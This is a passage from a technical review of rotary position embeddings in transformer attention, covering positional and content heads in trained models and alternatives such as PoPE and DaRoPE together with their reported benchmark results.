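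They also trained small transformers to recognise simple sets of strings and measured the greatest length at which each made no mistakes. When the answer depended only on the last symbol, RoPE reached greater lengths on average than a transformer without position encoding at six of the seven bases they tried. When it depended on the first symbol, or on whether "ab" occurred anywhere, RoPE did worse at every base. The ability to pick out nearby offsets therefore seems to make a model somewhat worse at tasks where it should ignore distance.

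A fixed first token lets a head recover absolute position. Its content and position are always the same, so a query's offset from it is the query's own position. Jerad and colleagues use such a token in a proof about rotations that repeat exactly after a whole number of steps. A head compares the query's phase with that of the first token. For example, if a component makes exactly half a turn per token, the head can tell whether the position is odd or even at any length. Models trained with such rotations recognised strings of even length well beyond the lengths in training, while models with standard RoPE did not at any base.

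### What the head passes on

When the head attends to a token at some offset, it outputs that token's value. RoPE doesn't rotate values, so the output doesn't contain the offset. If all the weight goes to the token three places back, the output is v_(m−3), and the same value 30 places back would have produced the same output. Later layers can only infer the offset indirectly, for instance because this head always attends three places back, or because the token's vector contains some information about its position from earlier layers.

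García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers describe RoPE's values as "position-blind" in *RoVE* (2026) and propose a remedy. They rotate each value by its position n, add up the weighted values as usual, and rotate the sum back by the query's position m. In the notation of binding, the output becomes

o_m = z^(−m) ⊙ Σ_n a_mn (v_n ⊙ z^n) = Σ_n a_mn (v_n ⊙ z^(−r))

Each value now arrives bound to its offset. A later layer with access to the original value could unbind it and read the offset from what remains, as the decoder for known content does.

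García-Castellanos and colleagues trained models of 124 million and 354 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, with and without the change. At that length, the change lowered the larger model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 15.64 to 15.52. On texts of 4,096 tokens, with a standard adjustment of the frequencies for longer inputs, it lowered perplexity from 48.61 to 18.40. The small gain at the training length suggests that models rarely need the exact offset in a head's output, or can usually get it some other way. They say they haven't established why the gain is so much larger on longer texts.

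The language model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the same correction for a different reason. It saves memory by using one stored vector as both key and value, so its values are rotated along with its keys. Without a correction, the output would contain absolute positions. Rotating the output back by the query's position replaces them with offsets.

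## Positional and content heads in trained language models

A head that always attends to the preceding token needs scores that depend on position and hardly at all on the tokens. A head that looks for a name mentioned a thousand tokens earlier needs scores that depend on the tokens and hardly at all on position. Both have to get them from the same formula:

S(r) = Σ_c |q_c| |k_c| cos(rθ_c + α_c − β_c)

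For the score to peak at one offset r_0 whatever the tokens are, β_c − α_c must equal r_0θ_c for every query and key. The query and key content must therefore be nearly constant across tokens, with phases set to that offset. The head also needs fast components, those with large θ_c, to separate neighbouring tokens. If the query and key lengths in a component multiply to A, its contribution to the score is A(1 − cos θ_c) higher for the token at r_0 than for its neighbour. A difference of 5 requires A ≈ 11 at θ_c = 1 but A ≈ 100,000 at θ_c = 0.01.

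A head that matches content needs components that barely rotate over the length of the text, because a fast-rotating component can change a match into a mismatch when either token moves by a few places.

Describing rotary embeddings as rotation matrices leads to the same expectations, so these expectations aren't specific to the binding interpretation. They also leave many questions unanswered, including how many heads of each type a model learns and in which layers.

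### Frequency use in Gemma 7B

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* reports the first detailed test, on Google's Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 components and use a base of 10,000. A component can contribute at most |q_c| |k_c| to a score, so Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each query and key component over ten Shakespeare quotations.

In every layer, the slowest components were the longest on average. Fast components had noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers. Results were almost the same for prompts in Italian, Chinese, Python and arithmetic. The values, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation is probably the cause. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* finds the same concentration on slow components in Llama-2-7B, and *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning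 of Large Language Models* finds a similar contrast between values and both queries and keys in Llama-3.2-3B.

The formula explains why content heads avoid fast components. When a head looks for content at an unknown distance, a fast component adds the cosine of an unpredictable angle, which is noise, and training can remove this noise by shrinking the component. The formula does not explain why most of Gemma's vector length is in slow components. The model learned that distribution, and the formula would also have allowed most of the length to be in fast components.

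Length is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a component that adds the same amount to every key's score has no effect after the softmax, however long it is. Slow components are the most likely to do this, so the measurements may overstate their importance.

Barbero and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a base of 500,000 and a context of 128,000 tokens, compared with Gemma's context of 8,000. Slow components dominated again. The long components began at a frequency of 500,000^(−40/64), or about 0.0003 (the paper gives 0.0001), compared with about 0.0006 in Gemma. Llama's base is 50 times larger than Gemma's, but this threshold fell only by a factor of about two. A component's speed of rotation seems to matter rather than its rank among the others, as one would expect from the formula.

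### Diagonal and previous-token heads

Two heads in Gemma's first layer have unusually strong fast components. One is a diagonal head, in which every token attends to itself, and the other is a previous-token head. The last layers of Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B each have a diagonal head with unusually strong fast components too. Barbero and colleagues found that they could reliably identify positional heads from their use of the highest frequencies alone.

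Their Theorem 5.3 shows that RoPE permits such heads. It applies their construction for an arbitrary offset to an offset of 1 and requires all tokens to share the same content, so every query is q and every key is q ⊙ z. The query is then the key rotated back by one step, or in FHRR terms the key unbound from the code for position 1, and the score peaks at the preceding token. Doubling the lengths of the query and key vectors quadruples the preceding token's lead in score, so for texts up to any fixed length, the head can give that token arbitrarily close to all of the attention weight. Using z^0 instead of z makes a diagonal head.

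A NoPE head cannot do either, according to their Proposition 5.2. Take a text that consists of a start token followed by the same word twice. The two copies have the same key, so they get the same score a from the last token. If the start token's score is b, each copy has a weight of

e^a / (e^b + 2e^a)

which is always below one half. The proof covers a head working in isolation, as in the first layer. In deeper layers, the causal mask may have made the two copies different.

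Barbero and colleagues tested how closely Gemma follows the construction by comparing its attention scores with the largest possible score for vectors of the same length. The two diagonal heads typically reached 70 to 80 percent of this maximum in the first layer and 80 to 90 percent in the last. The previous-token head reached only 18 to 45 percent, but the preceding token's score was still at least 10 higher than the current token's, which makes its attention weight more than 20,000 times larger.

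They attribute the previous-token head's weaker alignment to the difficulty of learning the rotation z. That isn't convincing, because z is the same for all tokens and the learned matrix W_k can absorb it. A likelier reason is that a diagonal head compares each token with itself, so it can match the token's key to its own query even if both differ from those of other tokens. In a previous-token head, the query and key come from different tokens, so only what all tokens have in common can align. The previous-token head is therefore the better test of constant content, and it gives weaker support than the diagonal head does.

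The formula does not explain why a model would learn diagonal heads. These heads copy information that the network already carries forward by other means, and Barbero and colleagues suggest that they might be a training "bug".

### The apostrophe head

Another head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In "I'm", for example, "m" attends to the apostrophe. An apostrophe directly before the current token scores about 7, the start token about 2, and other tokens between 0 and −12.

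The preference for the start token comes largely from one slow component, with θ ≈ 0.0002. Barbero and colleagues give its approximate coordinates:

| Vector | Coordinates | Dot product with the query | Divided by √256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query of an ordinary token | (−4.1, 11.3) | | |
| Key of an ordinary token | (11.2, −3.5) | −85.5 | −5.3 |
| Key of the start token | (−2.5, 1.3) | 24.9 | 1.6 |

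Without the contributions of other components, the difference of 6.9 makes the start token's weight about 1,000 times larger than an ordinary token's. All ordinary tokens have roughly the same vectors here, so the component only has to distinguish the start token from the rest.

Over 8,000 tokens this component turns by 1.6 radians, about a quarter of a full turn. Calculated from the published coordinates, the start token's contribution to the dot product rises from 25 to a peak of about 34 at 3,600 tokens and then falls to about 21. An ordinary token's contribution reaches its lowest point, about −141, at 4,500 tokens. Both turning points lie near the middle of the context, which limits how much the rotation weakens the contributions at either end. One component of one head isn't much evidence, but the binding formula predicts this arrangement for any slow component that carries content,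 and researchers could check it in thousands of heads. On much longer texts, the rotation would eventually reverse the sign of both contributions.

Attention to the apostrophe requires both the right content and the right position. Barbero and colleagues attribute this attention to the fast components. In terms of binding, the apostrophe's key would be long in those components, with phases set one step ahead, and other keys would be short there. A token's content would then determine how much its position counts.

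However, adding separate scores for content and position could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a token gets 5 points for being an apostrophe and 5 for being the preceding token, and the start token always gets 7. Only an apostrophe that is also the preceding token beats the start token. A RoPE head can do this by using slow components for content and fast ones for position. The published figures cover only the slow component, so they don't show which method Gemma uses.

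### Two behaviours that exclude each other

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) formally define when an attention head acts positionally or symbolically in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers*. For a given query and text, let a(k, j) be the score that token k would get at position j. A head acts positionally if a(k, j) depends only on j, so that shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged. It acts symbolically if a(k, j) depends only on k, so that each token keeps its score when it moves.

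A NoPE head in isolation is always symbolic. A RoPE head is positional whenever all the keys are equal. A RoPE head can't be exactly symbolic, except in trivial cases, because none of its standard frequencies is zero.

A head that is both positional and symbolic must give every token the same score, since a(k, j) can then depend on neither k nor j. The paper's first theorem extends this to heads that are nearly both. In the actual text, token j stands at position j, and the difference between two scores splits into two steps:

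a(j, j) − a(l, l) = [a(j, j) − a(l, j)] + [a(l, j) − a(l, l)]

The first bracket replaces the token at a fixed position, which changes nothing in a positional head. The second moves a fixed token, which changes nothing in a symbolic head. Let D_pos and D_sym be the averages of the two squared brackets over all pairs of positions. The variance of the scores is half the average squared difference, and (x + y)² is at most 2x² + 2y², so

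Var ≤ D_pos + D_sym

If both averages are small, the scores are nearly equal and the head spreads its attention almost uniformly.

A head can still be neither purely positional nor purely symbolic, and the apostrophe head is an example. Replacing the apostrophe changes the score at that position, and moving the apostrophe changes its own score, so D_pos and D_sym are both large. The theorem holds for this head but gives little information about it. In the binding account this is the normal case, because every term of the score combines content and position. The extremes are purely positional heads, where the content is constant, and purely symbolic heads, where the components hardly rotate.

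### Measuring the behaviours

To apply the definitions to real models, Urrutia and colleagues used prompts with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one of the people. They treated each statement as a block, chose nine evenly spaced blocks, and swapped pairs of them. For each swap, they recorded the average attention on the two blocks, which gave one pair of numbers before the swap and another after. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the two pairs, and the symbolic score is the same similarity after reversing one pair. Swaps count for more when the two blocks receive very different attention.

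*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention in Transformers* tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B) and Qwen2 (0.5B and 1.5B), which have 2,064 heads in total. In Gemma-2-2B, early layers were mostly positional and late layers mostly symbolic. An online summary of the paper gives a median positional score of 0.83 in layers 1 to 13 and 0.56 in layers 14 to 26, and a correlation of −0.91 between positional and symbolic scores. *Deconstructing Positional Information* also reports that training with RoPE makes information collect in a single head in the early layers, and argues that all multiplicative encodings have this effect.

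Much of the negative correlation that Urrutia and colleagues take as strong support for the exclusion theorem follows from the metric itself. Suppose one block has all the attention before a swap, so the pair is (1, 0), and the pair after the swap points at an angle ψ to it. The positional score is then cos ψ and the symbolic score is sin ψ, so one can rise only if the other falls. For any swap, the squares of the two scores add up to at least 1, so no head can score low on both, even if it is neither positional nor symbolic.

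This metric would be misleading for the apostrophe head. Swapping away the block with the apostrophe moves the head's attention to the start token, leaving almost none on either block. If the small amounts left on the two blocks are equal, the head scores 0.71 on both measures and appears to mix the two behaviours.

The labels also depend on the prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, symbolic behaviour dominated when the question was about the first statement, and behaviour gradually became more positional as the answer moved to later statements.

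Urrutia and colleagues also treated each frequency component as a small head and computed its positional and symbolic scores. Across heads and layers, slow components behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The fastest scored high on both, which suggests uniform attention. This seems to conflict with the role of fast components in Gemma 7B's positional heads, but the method may explain the difference. A statement takes up about six tokens, and a component with θ = 1 completes a turn in 6.3 tokens, so averaging over a block hides most of what such a component does.

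### Tasks for a single head

Urrutia and colleagues also designed tasks that require either positional or symbolic behaviour, and proved which heads can solve them. In the index task, the input is a list of n symbols followed by a number j, and the answer is the symbol at position j. No symbolic head can solve this task, but a positional head can with a single frequency of π/n. All its keys are the same vector, and the phase of the query encodes the position to look up. In the retrieval task, the input is a list of symbols with attached numbers, and the head must find the entry for a given symbol. A simple positional head fails at this task, but a head without rotation solves it by giving each symbol its own direction.

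They then trained one-layer models with one head and one frequency on inputs of 33 tokens, varying the frequency from 0 to about 0.19 radians per token. As the proofs suggest, the index task failed at low frequencies and retrieval failed at higher ones. Because the researchers set the frequency, the result shows that it caused these failures, which measurements on already trained models can't show. The highest frequency makes only one full turn over the input, so even the "high" frequencies in this experiment are much slower than RoPE's fastest component.

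Accuracy also varied with the answer's position. When the frequency was too low for the index task, accuracy was worst in the middle of the list, where tokens on both sides can easily be mistaken for the right one. When the frequency was too high for retrieval, accuracy was best in the middle, because the best phase for a component that rotates too much is centred on the middle of the input, as in Gemma's apostrophe head.

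A third task asks for the last occurrence of a symbol that appears more than once, so it needs both content and position. Urrutia and colleagues prove that neither a purely positional nor a purely symbolic head can solve it, and that two frequencies are enough. One frequency is zero and scores the match. The other is low and adds a small bonus for recent tokens, too small to outweigh a mismatch:

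S = cos(angle between the symbols) + cos(rθ_2)

In training, heads with one frequency failed, while heads with two succeeded as long as θ_2 was not too high. But the solution adds a content score to a position score, and no component combines the two. Even a task that needs both content and position therefore doesn't require them to interact within a component.

### Newer models and advance predictions

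Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, avoid the weakness of measuring lengths by removing one component from a head's scores and measuring how much the attention weights change. In a separate test, they keep the component but undo its rotation, which isolates the effect of position. They mainly study Qwen3-4B, with checks on two other Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

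Heads that retrieve information from far back in the text depended on slow components, and undoing the rotation of those components usually changed little. This is partly automatic, because slow components have barely turned. Removing them does change the attention, which confirms that they carry content. Above a certain frequency band, undoing the rotation changed the attention about as much as removing the component, so those components carry position. Many heads showed both patterns.

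Shi and colleagues then trained models with 380 million parameters to see what determines where this band lies. With training texts of 2,048 tokens and a base of 10,000, the band fell on components that complete a turn in 2,650 to 3,533 tokens. With a base of 1,000,000, it fell on different components with similar periods, 2,650 to 4,080 tokens. Doubling the training length moved the band to a period of 6,283 tokens. In all three models, the period was between 1.3 and 2 times the training length.

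The index task leads to the same range. A single component can distinguish n positions if its period is at least n, and the proved solution has a period of 2n. The proof predates these measurements, but nobody used it to predict them. In a model trained on 2,048 tokens, undoing the rotation of only the two components in the band lowered average retrieval accuracy from 27.7 to 21.6 percent and left common-sense accuracy unchanged at about 42.6 percent.

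The link between retrieval and slow components varies across model families. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that intervening on the slow components of 30 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy to 86–91 percent, while the same intervention on matched control heads left it at 100 percent. But a comparison of retrieval heads across models found effects of opposite sign in OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5, and almost no effect in Llama 3.1.

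One study, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), did make its prediction before the test. It used a 12-layer model with one head per layer, trained on a number puzzle, where each number gives how many places to go back, and a letter puzzle, where each letter identifies the next entry to find. Accuracy peaked once the heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The number puzzle required both types of head, while the letter puzzle required only symbolic ones. In a positional head, the keys pointed in nearly the same direction and the angles of the queries encoded the offset, as the construction requires.

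From that construction they derived an upper limit on the right token's lead over its closest rival. For a positional head with one frequency and vectors of length one, the limit is at most 2π²/n² for n tokens, because somewhere in a long text the component almost returns to its starting angle. For a symbolic head with eight letters, it is 1 − cos(π/4 − nθ). At 100 tokens, with the frequency they took from the trained model (θ = 0.0027), the limit is 0.002 for the positional head and 0.13 for the symbolic head. Accuracy on the letter puzzle should therefore hold up much better as inputs get longer.

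The model trained on the letter puzzle stayed above 90 percent accuracy up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while the one trained on the number puzzle barely coped with longer inputs. The theory correctly predicted which model would do better, but by the same formula the symbolic head's lead should have vanished at about 290 tokens. The theory doesn't account for the trained heads having many frequencies, because it allows only one.

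The same contrast appeared when the researchers gave GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 one-step versions of the puzzles without letting them reason first. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 10 percent with numbers and above 65 percent with letters. These results are weaker evidence about RoPE, because the companies haven't published how these models encode position, and counting back an exact number of places could be hard for other reasons.

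## Content phase acting as position in the indirect indexing experiment

In RoPE, the phase of each query or key component can carry information about the token, and the rotation then shifts the same phase according to the token's position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* that this mixes what a token is with where it is, and that transformers learn less well as a result.

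They start from the polar form of the score, in which the phase difference β_c − α_c between key and query shifts the offset where component c peaks. They call this difference the interaction term. In binding notation, it is the negative of the phase of the content product w_c.

Suppose a component with θ = 1 represents the letter A by a phase of 0 and the letter B by a phase of 2 radians. For a query for A, an A at offset zero contributes cos 0 = 1, and an A two tokens back contributes cos(0 − 2) ≈ −0.42. But a B two tokens back contributes cos(2 − 2) = 1, the same as the A at offset zero. From this component alone, the head can't distinguish the right letter at one position from the wrong letter at another.

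FHRR predicts the confusion between content and position, because binding adds their phases and the two terms can't be recovered from the sum. But it also suggests that the confusion should be small in long vectors. One content can be mistaken for another shifted by *a* tokens only if their phases differ by aθ_c in every component, and random phases in 512 elements hardly ever come close to this. In the 32 components of an attention head, chance similarities are four times larger, so partial confusions are more common. The algebra doesn't determine how much they harm a trained network.

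### The indirect indexing task

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues designed a task that needs both kinds of match. The model reads a string of letters, one letter from that string and a shift, and has to name the letter at that shift. In

QEOHoUbKfeSrMVNlCzXu, z, -3, N

the answer is N, which stands three places to the left of z. Each string has 20 to 40 different letters, with capitals and small letters counting as different, and the shift is between −15 and +15. The models had eight layers with eight heads each and trained on a million examples. Accuracy is the average over three random seeds.

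| Position encoding | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Added sinusoidal positions | 1.90 | 0.04 |
| Added learned positions | 10.08 | 0.19 |
| RoPE | 11.16 | 2.45 |
| ALiBi in half the heads | 27.35 | 10.77 |
| RoPE on half the coordinates | 28.50 | 6.10 |
| PoPE | 94.82 | 2.91 |

ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues propose polar coordinate positional embedding (PoPE). A random guess among the 52 possible letters would be right 1.9 percent of the time, so the model with sinusoidal positions learned nothing useful.

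The gap between RoPE and PoPE is large, and the score formula doesn't fully explain it. A 64-coordinate RoPE head has 16 components that turn by half a radian or less over 50 tokens, about the length of the longest examples. The head could use these to locate the z by its content with little interference from position. Rotating only half the coordinates leaves the rest with no interference from position, yet accuracy stayed below 30 percent. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute this to the interaction term in the rotated half, which would still hinder matches on position alone.

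In principle, though, a RoPE transformer can solve the task. For shifts to the left, each letter's vector can collect the letters up to 15 places before it, with one fixed-offset head per distance. The last token then finds the z and reads from its vector the letter three places earlier. For shifts to the right, the target letter's vector already contains the letters before it, so the last token can look for the letter that has the given letter at the given distance before it. This takes 15 of the model's 64 heads. The result therefore probably reflects what a model learns from a million examples rather than what it could represent. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues say they kept the training set small to test how efficiently the models learn.

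A RoPE head can also set its offset from content, by giving the query the right phases, but this does not directly provide the shift of −3 that the task requires. The head's offset is relative to the query's own position, whereas the task's shift is relative to the z, whose distance from the end varies from one example to the next.

### How PoPE computes a score

PoPE takes the same queries and keys as RoPE but treats each of the d coordinates as a separate component. It first passes the coordinate through the softplus function,

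sp(x) = ln(1 + e^x)

which is always positive. Coordinates of 2, 0 and −2 become 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13. These numbers are the lengths of the components, and nothing else about the content enters the score.

The phase comes from position alone. A query at position m gets the phase mθ_c and a key at position n gets nθ_c, with one frequency per coordinate:

θ_c = b^(−(c−1)/d), for c = 1, …, d

(The paper's formula omits the minus sign.) A 64-coordinate head therefore has 64 frequencies instead of 32, spread over nearly the same range.

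Finally, each head adds a learned phase δ_c to every key, one per frequency and the same for all tokens. The score is

S = Σ_c sp(q_c) sp(k_c) cos(rθ_c − δ_c)

Each component now peaks at an offset of δ_c/θ_c, or a whole number of periods away from it, whatever the two tokens are. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues restrict δ_c to values between −2π and 0. By this formula, a component with θ = 1 favours the preceding token if δ_c is 1 − 2π, or about −5.28. That value is most of a full turn from zero, where δ_c starts in their language models.

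### Content as weights on a kernel

PoPE keeps the phasor that encodes position but drops the content phases that RoPE binds to it. The content products sp(q_c) sp(k_c) are always positive, so if all the learned phases are zero, the score is a positive-definite kernel in the offset, by Bochner's theorem, for every query and key. Its maximum is therefore always at offset zero. In RoPE, however, for any query and any chosen offset, some key makes the score peak at that offset.

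This also removes the ambiguity between q at position m and q ⊙ z^a at position m − a, which made it impossible to recover the position from a RoPE vector whose content is unknown. The vector q ⊙ z^a is not a possible content in PoPE, because its components have phases of their own. Anyone who knows the frequencies and the learned phases can read the position from the angles of a PoPE key without knowing the token.

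However, FHRR also needs phases to tell symbols apart, because the contributions of unrelated phasor vectors cancel, which positive numbers can't do. If the coordinates of queries and keys are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, an unrelated key at offset zero scores on average about 70 percent as much as a key identical to the query. The head can still tell tokens apart, because adding the same amount to every key's score doesn't change the softmax output, and training can make components nearly vanish by pushing coordinates far below zero. But a component's contribution at its peak is never negative, however poorly the query and key match. *Generalized Holographic Reduced Representations*, unlike PoPE, encodes content in the phasors of its token vectors and binds position to them, so content and position share the phases as they do in RoPE.

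PoPE doesn't completely separate content from position either. Suppose one component peaks at an offset of 1 and another at an offset of 4. A key scores highest one token back if most of its weight is in the first component, and four tokens back if most is in the second. Content can still influence the preferred offset through the components' weights, though it can no longer move their peaks.

### Music, genomes and text

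Gopalakrishnan and colleagues then compared the two encodings on real sequences. They chose music and DNA because exact relative positions seem to matter in both, and thought it much less clear that language needs the same separation. Lower scores are better in all the comparisons.

| Data | Measure | RoPE | PoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales | Loss | 0.5081 | 0.4889 |
| Piano performances (MAESTRO) | Loss | 1.501 | 1.486 |
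| Human reference genome | Loss | 4.217 | 4.152 |
| Web text, 124 million parameters | Perplexity | 21.55 | 21.33 |
| Web text, 253 million parameters | Perplexity | 18.88 | 18.55 |
| Web text, 774 million parameters | Perplexity | 15.85 | 15.45 |

On OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text used to train GPT-2, PoPE lowers perplexity by 1.0, 1.7 and 2.5 percent as the models grow. The gain is consistent but tiny compared with the gap in indirect indexing. Ordinary text apparently seldom requires the ability that indirect indexing tests, or RoPE models achieve the same result in other ways.

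On six standard language tests, average accuracy rose from 45.33 percent with RoPE to 46.19 percent in the smallest model, from 48.76 to 48.78 in the middle one, and from 51.80 to 52.46 in the largest. The smallest model's gain came from a single test, filling in missing words in children's books, and its average on the other five was slightly lower than with RoPE. The largest model improved on all six.

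Removing parts of PoPE helps to locate the gain in perplexity:

| Variant | 124 million | 253 million |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 21.55 | 18.88 |
| PoPE without softplus | 21.57 | 18.93 |
| PoPE with ReLU instead of softplus | 21.55 | 18.90 |
| PoPE without learned phases | 21.42 | 18.57 |
| Full PoPE | 21.33 | 18.55 |

The version without softplus has learned phases and twice as many frequencies as RoPE, but does no better than RoPE. The extra frequencies alone therefore don't explain the gain.

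The theory doesn't easily explain the ReLU result. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so this version keeps content out of the phase as thoroughly as full PoPE, yet it doesn't beat RoPE either. Removing the interaction term is evidently not enough to improve on RoPE. One possible reason is that ReLU passes no training signal to a coordinate stuck at zero, whereas softplus always passes some. The same comparison on indirect indexing would be more informative because the effect there is much larger.

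PoPE also changes which frequencies a model uses. In the RoPE model with 124 million parameters, only a few frequencies had long components, much as in Gemma. In the PoPE model, the lengths were more even, with long components at the highest frequencies in every layer except the first. The two measurements aren't quite comparable, because softplus turns a coordinate of zero into a length of 0.69. The learned phases moved away from zero only at the higher frequencies.

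### Texts longer than those in training

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained the language models on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested them on books of up to 10,240 tokens without further training. RoPE's perplexity rose sharply, and more so in larger models, while PoPE's stayed largely stable. PoPE also did better than YaRN, which rescales RoPE's frequencies. The YaRN models were fine-tuned on texts of 4,096 tokens and deteriorated beyond that length. Fine-tuning PoPE on the same texts, with its frequencies unchanged, improved its results further.

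They attribute RoPE's failure to content phases in the slow components, whose effects appear only in texts longer than those used in training. The formula shows how this could happen. A component with a period of 10,240 tokens turns by only 36 degrees over the training length, so a RoPE head might use it to suppress a certain kind of token, with a content product of −5. At 5,120 tokens the component has made half a turn and its contribution is +5, so the head favours the tokens it learned to suppress.

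In PoPE the same component has a positive content product and, since the slow phases stayed at zero, a peak at offset zero. Its contribution falls throughout the first half turn, so the head shifts weight from distant tokens to nearby ones. Nearby text is usually enough to keep perplexity low, so stable perplexity at 10,240 tokens isn't good evidence that the model uses information from that far back.

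### An independent comparison

In *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE*, Lévy, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained PoPE and five other encodings under matched conditions, on different web text and with a context of 4,096 tokens. With the same base of 10,000, PoPE had slightly higher perplexity than RoPE at every size: 19.22 against 18.95 at 124 million parameters, 15.28 against 15.16 at 350 million, and 17.81 against 17.70 at 1 billion. PoPE's small gain in language modelling doesn't seem to hold when the data and training settings change.

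PoPE kept part of its advantage on long texts. For tokens 8,000 to 16,000 of a book, the largest PoPE model had a perplexity of 42.9. RoPE's perplexity exceeded 450 even with a base of 500,000, and was higher still with a base of 10,000. But PoPE was far from stable, since its perplexity within the training length was about 17. These tests reached greater distances than the original ones, so the slow components could rotate further.

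Lévy and colleagues also found a fault in how PoPE's published code loads finite datasets. After they fixed it and tuned the models further, PoPE's losses on both music datasets were lower than in the original paper. They also removed duplicated stretches from the genome test data. PoPE still had the lowest loss on the genome, 4.3127, but its lead over the better of two RoPE baselines was less than 0.004, compared with 0.065 in the original paper.

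Nobody seems to have published an independent run of indirect indexing. The closest substitute is a set of 15 small synthetic tasks in the same comparison. PoPE did best on tasks from formal language theory, such as reversing a string, but was weaker on retrieval and on tests of position. In one of these weaker tasks, the model must give the digit a given number of places from the end, and in another, the value attached to a given key. These two tasks resemble the two halves of indirect indexing, so PoPE's weakness on them is hard to reconcile with the claim that it makes both kinds of match easier.

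PoPE had a larger advantage in a test with distractors. The prompt gives a codeword for one topic, continues with about 2,000 unrelated tokens, gives a different codeword for a second topic and then asks about the first. PoPE preferred the right codeword in 51 percent of cases, and RoPE with the same base did so in 22 percent. Raising RoPE's base to 500,000 increased its score to 78 percent, so changing the frequencies helped more than removing content from the phase.

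PoPE also takes more compute to run. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues calculate that it adds 5.9 percent to the arithmetic of a layer in their largest model at 1,024 tokens and 17.4 percent at 4,096. Lévy and colleagues measured a bigger slowdown. Their 1-billion-parameter model processed 43,400 tokens per second with PoPE and 61,700 with RoPE.

### When the interaction helps

The term that PoPE removes also lets a RoPE head vary its offset with content. One token can set its query phases to −3θ_c to attend three places back, and another can use −5θ_c in the same head to attend five places back. A PoPE head must instead give more weight to components whose fixed peaks fall near the right offset, or the model must use a separate head for each offset.

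*Deconstructing Positional Information* gives some evidence that RoPE's coupling is useful. Small six-layer models had to find two trigger words in a random sequence and report roughly how far apart they were. Of the six encodings compared, which didn't include PoPE, RoPE learned fastest and reached the highest test accuracy. Positional processing was concentrated in one first-layer head, and switching it off lowered the RoPE model's accuracy by about 60 percent. When the models only had to count trigger words, RoPE nearly matched the encodings that don't favor particular distances.

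*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for a simpler skill. In its small models, replacing absolute positions with RoPE weakened the previous-token heads and made the models less accurate at learning from examples in the prompt. More varied training data could make up for this. The paper suggests that RoPE's multiplicative structure may make simple copying from a fixed offset harder to learn, but doesn't test this separately.

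Several rival designs leave content in the phase or put more of it there. DaRoPE, which Lévy and colleagues propose, keeps ordinary rotations in the components that complete at least one turn within the training length. In the slower ones, it replaces the position m by a number that each head computes from the token's vector x_m:

p = L · σ(u · x_m + a · logit(m/L))

Here L is the training length, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and logit is its inverse. The head learns the vector u and the number a. If u is zero and a is 1, p equals m. Otherwise, tokens with related content can get similar values of p and interact as if they were neighbours, however far apart they are. In terms of binding, this is fractional power encoding with a learned exponent.

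In the distractor test, DaRoPE preferred the right codeword in 86 percent of cases. Shuffling the values of p between tokens removed most of this advantage, so the advantage depends on matching each value to its token. Content in the phase is apparently not harmful in itself. DaRoPE confines the content to slow components and keeps p between 0 and L, which prevents angles outside the trained range.

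In the encoding of Wang and colleagues, Token-Aware Phase Attention (TAPA), content affects the phase more radically. One half of the query and key coordinates determines the size of the score and the other half how fast it oscillates:

S ∝ (q_A · k_A) cos(2π |r|^0.1 · q_P · k_P / √(d/2))

Each pair of tokens thus has its own frequency, so there is no common base vector z and the rules of fractional power encoding no longer apply. Models with 7 billion parameters were trained on 8,000-token texts and then briefly on 32,000-token ones. TAPA's perplexity was 11.74 at 32,000 tokens and 11.75 at 64,000, while RoPE's rose from 12.96 to over 2,000. PoPE removes content from the phase and TAPA adds more of it, yet both extrapolate better than RoPE, so the what–where confusion can't be the only reason RoPE does poorly on long texts.

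*Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (Movahedi, Carstensen et al., 2025) likewise lets the input determine the rotation angles. Other methods use separate components for content and position. HoPE stops rotating the slow components, which leaves them free for content. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer et al. (2026) apply only fast rotations, and only to some of the coordinates. They tested this in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

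The largest of these experiments compares DaRoPE with HoPE in models of 50 billion parameters, with about 2.6 billion active per token. Lévy and colleagues trained one model of each kind on 617 billion tokens. Average accuracy on 15 ordinary benchmarks was almost the same, 54.7 percent for DaRoPE and 54.3 for HoPE. On questions whose answers draw on several documents in a long text, DaRoPE scored 21.1 and HoPE 14.6. The experiment included neither RoPE nor PoPE, and the largest published test of PoPE appears to have used the model with 1 billion parameters.

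## Longer contexts through fractional positions and changed frequencies

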